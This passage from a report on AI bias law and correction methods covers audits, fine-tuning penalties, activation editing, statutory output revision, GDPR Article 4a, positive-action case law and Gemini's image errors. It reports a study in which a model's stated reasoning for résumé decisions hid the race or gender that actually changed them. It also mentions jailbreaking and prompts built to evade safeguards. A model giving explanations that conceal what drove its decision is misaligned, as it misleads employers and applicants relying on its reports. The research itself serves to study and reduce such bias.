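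But individual judgments were unreliable. When different participants saw the same pair, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some also accepted stereotypes they believed to be true. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. A crowd can therefore point auditors to cases they have overlooked, but a low ranking is not evidence that a case is harmless.

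### Making the tests more reliable

Zollo and colleagues recommend measures that reflect how a model's output affects the later decision. For CV summaries, that means measuring who gets an interview instead of how closely the text matches a reference summary. Before buying a tool, an employer could have recruiters judge its summaries of the same CVs under different names. Neither Zollo and colleagues nor Nghiem and colleagues tested human recruiters, so it is uncertain how much a summary's wording changes a real recruiter's decision.

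They also suggest testing with several sets of attacks, longer conversations and the settings users are likely to choose. Vohra and Ravikiran call for using several question formats, deliberately planting a disparity, and checking that applications are equally strong across groups in every subsample. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) studies how models assigned different identities behave in discussion with one another.

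More tests also give a company more results to choose from. Black and colleagues therefore propose that companies register their tests in advance and record every analysis they run. The AI Act's requirement for dated and signed test reports could help if regulators read it to include tests that a provider abandoned. A regulator could also test models on data the company has never seen, but would have to replace the data regularly because developers can gradually fit their models even to a hidden test.

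Nghiem and colleagues propose a cheaper check for individual applicants. The employer generates each summary twice under the same name and has a person review the case if the wording of the two differs a lot. This would catch roughly three quarters of the cases in which the name makes a large difference, and the employer would not need to know anyone's race or sex.

Interview records are the measure closest to a legal claim, but small employers have too few of them. If about 37% of applicants get interviews, an employer would need nearly 1,500 applicants in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points between them. A smaller employer would have to combine its records with those of other companies that use the same tool.

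## Correcting bias within the law

To correct a bias in a generative model, providers can change the training data or the training itself. Deployers can usually change only the instructions in the prompt and what happens to the answers, although those that run an open-weight model can also alter its internal calculations. These corrections differ widely in cost and effect, and a correction that treats people differently by race or sex may itself be unlawful.

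### Training data and fine-tuning

Hacker and colleagues want the AI Act's rules on training data to cover general-purpose models too. They concede that nobody can predict a model's output from its training data alone, so adjusting the data cannot guarantee lawful output. They would instead require providers to use state-of-the-art methods to select and prepare the data.

In *MASCRDM*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply such checks during fine-tuning, when a developer adapts an already trained model with a smaller set of examples. Legal experts first turned AI laws into rules about bias. A language model trained on these rules checks each batch of examples before the main model learns from it, and either rewrites a suspect example or reduces its influence on training, for instance to a quarter of the usual level.

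The system also changes what the main model learns to do. It uses sentences in three versions: one makes an adverse claim about a stereotyped group, one makes the same claim about another group, and a neutral one mentions no group. For each of the first two, it adds a penalty:

penalty = max(0, M + L(neutral) − L(group))

L is the average negative log-probability of the words in a sentence, so a more likely sentence has a lower L. M is a margin. If L is 3.0 for the neutral sentence and 2.6 for the claim about women, and M is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty falls to zero once L for the claim about women reaches 3.1.

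The researchers tested the system on two small models, using ordinary training examples to which they had added stereotypes. Besides BBQ, they used CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its counterpart about another group.

| | Qwen3 8B, uncorrected | Qwen3 8B, corrected | Llama 3.1 8B, uncorrected | Llama 3.1 8B, corrected |
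|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy, ambiguous questions | 46.2% | 51.7% | 41.5% | 52.0% |
| BBQ accuracy, disambiguated questions | 76.7% | 74.5% | 52.6% | 50.1% |
| BBQ bias, ambiguous (ideal 0) | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| BBQ bias, disambiguated (ideal 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | 64.5 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 64.9 |

Both models got better at the ambiguous questions and worse at the disambiguated ones, as would happen if they had simply become more likely to answer "not known". The CrowS-Pairs scores hardly changed, perhaps because the penalty compares each group's sentence with the neutral sentence but not with the other group's. If the claim scores 3.1 for women and 3.9 for men, neither version incurs a penalty, yet the model assigns each word of the claim about women more than twice the probability on average.

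Training took about 56% longer and used 2% more memory. Another method, Bias Unlearning, lowered Llama's bias on ambiguous questions further, to 1.7, but the model's accuracy on disambiguated questions fell to 41.3%. Hacker and colleagues point out that even after fine-tuning, users can still get harmful output through jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards.

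### Instructions in the prompt

Telling a model to ignore race and sex takes almost no effort, and it works in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined whether it still works when the prompt more closely resembles one an employer would write. They asked models to screen applicants, using materials that included 111 real résumés from the information technology field. They varied the applicants' names and tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

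With a bare prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, but kept the instructions against bias. With details about Meta, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

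Minor changes to the prompt removed the racial gap or brought it back. The researchers could no longer measure a gap when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but it returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was causing the gap, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted that language.

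A recruiter would not have noticed the bias from reading the models' explanations. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. These models are no longer the newest, but the experiment gives employers good reason to test an instruction in the full prompt they intend to use.

The AI Act may also restrict how deployers write prompts. Article 26 requires deployers who control a high-risk system's input data to ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. Hacker and colleagues argue that a deployer could breach this duty by writing prompts that refer only to men when the output will concern everyone.

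### Editing internal activations

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks located the part of these numbers that varies with race or gender and fixed it at a neutral value. Their method, affine concept editing, works as follows for race:

1. Run the model on invented texts that differ in whether they suggest a Black or a white person, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
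2. Subtract one average from the other, scale the result, and shorten or lengthen it to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the two groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' averages along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real application, move every activation to the midpoint along u and leave the rest of it unchanged.

For an activation v, the last step is:

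v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far v extends along the direction. If the groups' averages are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2, and an activation that measures 2.8 moves down by 0.8 to 2. The model then receives the same value along the direction whether the name suggests a Black or a white applicant.

In the realistic prompts, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in all cases and less than 1 in most. When the résumés had no names but mentioned a college, models had favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit reduced this preference too, even though the researchers had derived the direction from other texts, so the direction probably captures more than a reaction to names.

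The loss of general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B's score fell by 0.1 percentage points, Gemma-2 27B's by 0.5, Gemma-3 27B's by 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. The share of applicants each model accepted in previously unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points.

An employer that rents a closed model over the internet cannot use this method, because it has no access to the activations. The provider could apply the edit, preferably as an option for hiring alone, since a model used to advise doctors needs to account for a patient's sex. The study covered only Black and white applicants, and only men and women. The method also leaves neutral criteria in place, such as a penalty for career breaks.

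### Checking and revising answers

A deployer can also correct a model's output without changing the model. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) does this using criminal law and requires no training. One model sorts the user's request into one of five themes, such as discrimination or fraud. A second model answers the request, then receives the relevant articles of the French Penal Code, criticises its answer against them and rewrites it.

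The researchers tried it on 1,000 prompts designed to get around safeguards. They compared it with the critique and revision stage of Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic that uses general written principles instead of statutes. GPT-5 judged which answers were harmful:

| | Harmful before revision | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI | Time per prompt with Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
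| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 44 seconds |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% | 48 seconds |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 32 seconds |

Statutory AI took less than half as long to answer as Constitutional AI, partly because it went through one round of criticism instead of four. It still took more than half a minute, which would annoy most chatbot users. The figures combine all five themes, so the effect on discriminatory answers alone is unknown. Like China's test of generated content, the method also misses patterns across many answers.

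Another approach gives the model expert material to rely on while it writes. Xing and Gouliev (2025) applied this to medical diagnosis in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*. They presented DeepSeek V3 with ten emergency cases, described each patient in turn as Black, white, Hispanic or Asian, and compared where the three most important diagnoses appeared in the model's list. They then built an agentic workflow in which one agent searched the web and another consulted a database of cases with experts' diagnoses. They instructed the second agent to give the database a weight of 90% and the web results 10%.

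The average difference in rank between racial groups fell from 0.26 to 0.16 places. One of the 60 comparisons between groups became statistically significant, when none had been before, but this means little because about three could reach significance by chance. Xing and Gouliev do not state whether they kept the test cases out of the database. If the test cases were in it, the workflow may have looked up the answers, which would reduce differences between groups without making the model's own diagnoses any fairer. The study also did not check whether the diagnoses were equally accurate for every race.

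### Sensitive data and Article 4a

To check whether a correction works on real people, a company has to know which group each person belongs to. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

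The original AI Act contained an exception in Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, analysed soon after the Act came into force. It covered only providers of high-risk systems. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union deleted that paragraph and replaced it with the broader Article 4a. Two groups may now process special categories of data to detect and correct bias:

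- Providers of high-risk systems may do so to fulfil their duties under Article 10.
- Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of any other AI system or model, may do so if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination.

In both cases, the processing must be exceptional and "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed a test of mere necessity, and the Council and Parliament raised it, according to Cuatrecasas. The EU's two data protection bodies had urged legislators to keep the stricter test, the National Law Review reports. Article 4a then sets six conditions:

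1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
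6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition affects the choice of test. An audit that swaps names on invented résumés uses synthetic data, so a company that only wants to know whether its model reacts to names does not need data on real applicants' ethnicity. It has a much better case for using that data if it is looking for indirect discrimination, which matched résumés can miss.

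The fourth condition is harder to reconcile with good testing. Read literally, it stops small employers from sharing applicants' ethnicity with one another or with the vendor to get a large enough sample. An outside auditor may face the same obstacle, although a company could perhaps run the auditor's program on its own computers and share only the totals. Under the fifth condition, a company that retests after a model update may have to collect the data again.

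In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), DLA Piper expects Article 4a to give companies a clearer way to test recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing and medical triage for bias. Providers can already use the article to prepare for the duties that start in December 2027. But it only permits the use of sensitive data. It does not oblige applicants to reveal their ethnicity, and it expressly creates no duty to look for bias for deployers or for systems outside the high-risk category. A cautious company may decide that it is safer not to look for bias than to hold such data.

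### Corrections that favour a group

A company that knows its disparities could remove them by adding points to the disadvantaged group's scores or by lowering the pass mark for that group. Both measures treat individuals differently because of a protected characteristic, which is normally direct discrimination.

EU directives make an exception for positive action, allowing member states to adopt specific measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The Court of Justice has set narrow limits on this exception in cases about women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar German rule because a man could still get the post if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for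 women. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could place a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man.

A bonus of five points for every woman would therefore probably fail, because it is automatic and can lift a weaker candidate above a stronger one. A program that marked two candidates as equal and left the choice to a person who considered each individually would come closer to what *Marschall* allowed. The exception is addressed to member states, so a private employer would also have to check whether its national law allows it to act on its own.

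American law is stricter about adjusting scores. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may take such a step to avoid disparate impact only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. Older rulings allow some voluntary affirmative action plans, but they don't authorise changes to individual test scores.

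*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) made it easier for members of majority groups to sue. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that a state agency had discriminated against her because of her sexual orientation. The appeals court required majority-group plaintiffs to provide extra evidence of "background circumstances", meaning reasons to suspect that the employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. All nine justices rejected that rule (SCOTUSblog, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*). They sent the case back without deciding whether Ames had suffered discrimination.

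Title VII already protected white people, men and heterosexual people, so *Ames* changed the evidence they need to bring a claim, not the conduct the law prohibits. Five federal circuits had imposed a heavier burden on these plaintiffs, and more of their claims may now get past the point where a judge can dismiss them without a trial, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Ends Heightened Evidentiary Hurdle for "Majority Group" Plaintiffs* (2025). The rules of proof may change again. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that he would be willing to reconsider the whole three-step test for circumstantial evidence of discrimination, as Amy Howe reports.

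These rules matter for language models because several recent models slightly favour names associated with minorities. If a white applicant in the EU showed that an employer using such a model rejected his résumé but accepted the same one under a distinctively Black name, he could claim direct discrimination, even if the employer meant well. Positive action would be a poor defence because nobody adopted the preference as a positive-action measure or established that the favoured group was at a disadvantage in that workplace, and the model did not limit its preference to equally qualified candidates.

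In the United States, a white applicant would have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate, and after *Ames* a court must assess his evidence by the same standard as a Black applicant's. His case would be stronger if the employer had told the model to favour minority applicants, or had learned from an audit that the model favoured them and kept it for that reason.

The employer should not cancel the preference by deducting points from Black applicants, since that would be another adjustment by race. Hiding names, editing the model's activations or choosing another model would be safer, because these measures apply the same procedure to everyone. Hiding names may not be enough by itself, given how models reacted to a mention of Morehouse.

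### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Switching to a different model for everyone can reduce a disparity without adjusting anyone's score based on race. For classifiers, this approach relies on many different models being about equally accurate. Suppose a bank trains 200 credit models with different inputs and random starting points. Thirty of them predict repayment almost as well as the best one, but their impact ratios range from 0.71 to 0.88. The model with a ratio of 0.88 is a candidate for a less discriminatory alternative. The bank then has to confirm the ratio on new data, because it may have been due to chance.

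An employer that uses a language model usually cannot retrain it, but it can switch models or rewrite the prompt in an afternoon. For example, combining five models, four instructions and three answer formats gives 60 versions to compare. Having these options weakens an employer's argument that it had no practical alternative. They could also matter in Europe, where a cheap and equally good substitute suggests that the employer's practice is not necessary.

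The difficult part is showing that two models are equally good. A bank can check which of its models best predicted repayment, but few employers know which language model would have chosen the better workers. An employer that wants to defend its choice therefore needs to measure job performance as well as disparities.

Trying many versions also makes a lucky result more likely. If all 60 versions have a true gap of 3 percentage points, and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the smallest measured gap will average about 0.7 points. An employer that picked that version would think it had removed most of the gap, when the true gap was still 3 points. The employer needs to retest the version it picks on new applications, in the full prompt it will use.

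The timing of a switch between models can affect whether it is lawful. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court accepted that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The city's mistake was to discard the results after it had seen them. By analogy, an employer has a stronger legal position if it compares models before a recruitment round. If it runs the same applicants through a second model because it dislikes the racial makeup of the first shortlist, those who lose their places could sue. Rerunning the selection with a language model is quicker and less conspicuous than repeating a firefighters' exam. It takes minutes and may leave no trace unless the employer keeps records.

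### Google's Gemini images

In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave users pictures of Black American Founding Fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people because such tools tend to draw white men by default. After widespread criticism, Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people and acknowledged that the tuning had failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people.

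The correction was reasonable for a prompt such as "a surgeon", which leaves the person's race and sex open. But the race and sex of a German soldier in 1943 are largely known, and those of the American founders of 1776 are a matter of record. Gemini applied much the same correction to both kinds of prompt and so produced historically false images.

The episode also shows why demographic counts are a poor test of a correction. A tester who only counted faces would have given the diverse soldiers a good score. To catch the mistake, the tester would have needed historical prompts for which a diverse group was the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues similarly test whether language models can tell when a difference between groups matters.

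Hacker and colleagues cite the episode as an example of the tension between inclusiveness, historical accuracy and what people expect to see. Leaving the defaults alone can also produce inaccurate images, as when a tool draws only male surgeons. But a developer whose tool varies the race or sex of the people it depicts needs a way to recognise when the prompt has already determined them.

### Random variation and a corridor of permissible output

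Hacker and colleagues still think random variation can be useful, and compare it to a search engine shuffling its results. An image tool could choose each person's sex and ethnic background at random whenever the user has not specified them, so that its pictures would approach a chosen distribution over time.

Even with random variation, some sets of pictures will not be diverse. If the tool draws women in 30% of its pictures of surgeons, a user who asks for four will get four men about 24% of the time. Even if the tool draws women and men equally often, this will happen to one user in sixteen. The tool could instead balance each set of four, but then the pictures would no longer be random. Neither approach affects how the tool portrays people.

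Hacker and colleagues also consider compulsory filters that replace non-inclusive wording or images. They conclude that such filters are largely unsuitable for a general law, because people disagree about which language is inclusive, languages differ in grammar, and compulsory wording raises free speech questions. They cite a 2018 order of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on the limits to forcing a company to publish an opinion, in that case an apology. In the United States, a law prescribing inclusive wording would face a First Amendment challenge.

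Their alternative is a "corridor" of permissible output. The provider would train a model on content that ranges from standard to highly inclusive, and the law would require the provider to let deployers choose a level within that range. At every level, the model would have to maintain a minimum of inclusiveness and filter out toxic or discriminatory content. In a simplified example where women make up 30% of the workforce, a tool that draws chief executives could offer settings from 30% to 50% women. The middle setting would produce about 40%.

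The corridor has an advantage over a single compulsory target because people who disagree about how to portray a profession can choose different settings. A publisher of career guides for girls might want equal shares of women and men, while a news site illustrating an article about the lack of women executives might want the current proportions. Disclosed settings could also satisfy the US federal order on ideological neutrality.

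Historical accuracy is harder to accommodate. Any fixed minimum of diversity would make a picture of the signing of the Declaration of Independence inaccurate, so the law would need an exception for prompts with a factual answer. The provider would then need a model that can recognise such prompts, which Gemini failed to do. Some cases would remain disputed, such as a painting of the Last Supper or a film scene with a deliberately diverse cast. In those cases the provider should follow the user's explicit request, because the user may want either a faithful picture or an imaginative one.

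Free expression is a stronger objection to the minimum than to the choice of settings. A legislator who fixes the minimum decides how private companies must portray society, and a later government could use the same power to require less diversity. Limiting the minimum to content that is already unlawful would avoid most of this problem, but it would still allow the all-male surgeons, the kind of output that Hacker and colleagues want to change. A duty to offer settings and explain the default would interfere less with speech, though a deployer could still choose the least inclusive setting.

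The corridor suits pictures and stories of imaginary people. An employer that uses a model to screen real applicants cannot choose how equally to treat them, because each rejected applicant has a right not to suffer discrimination.
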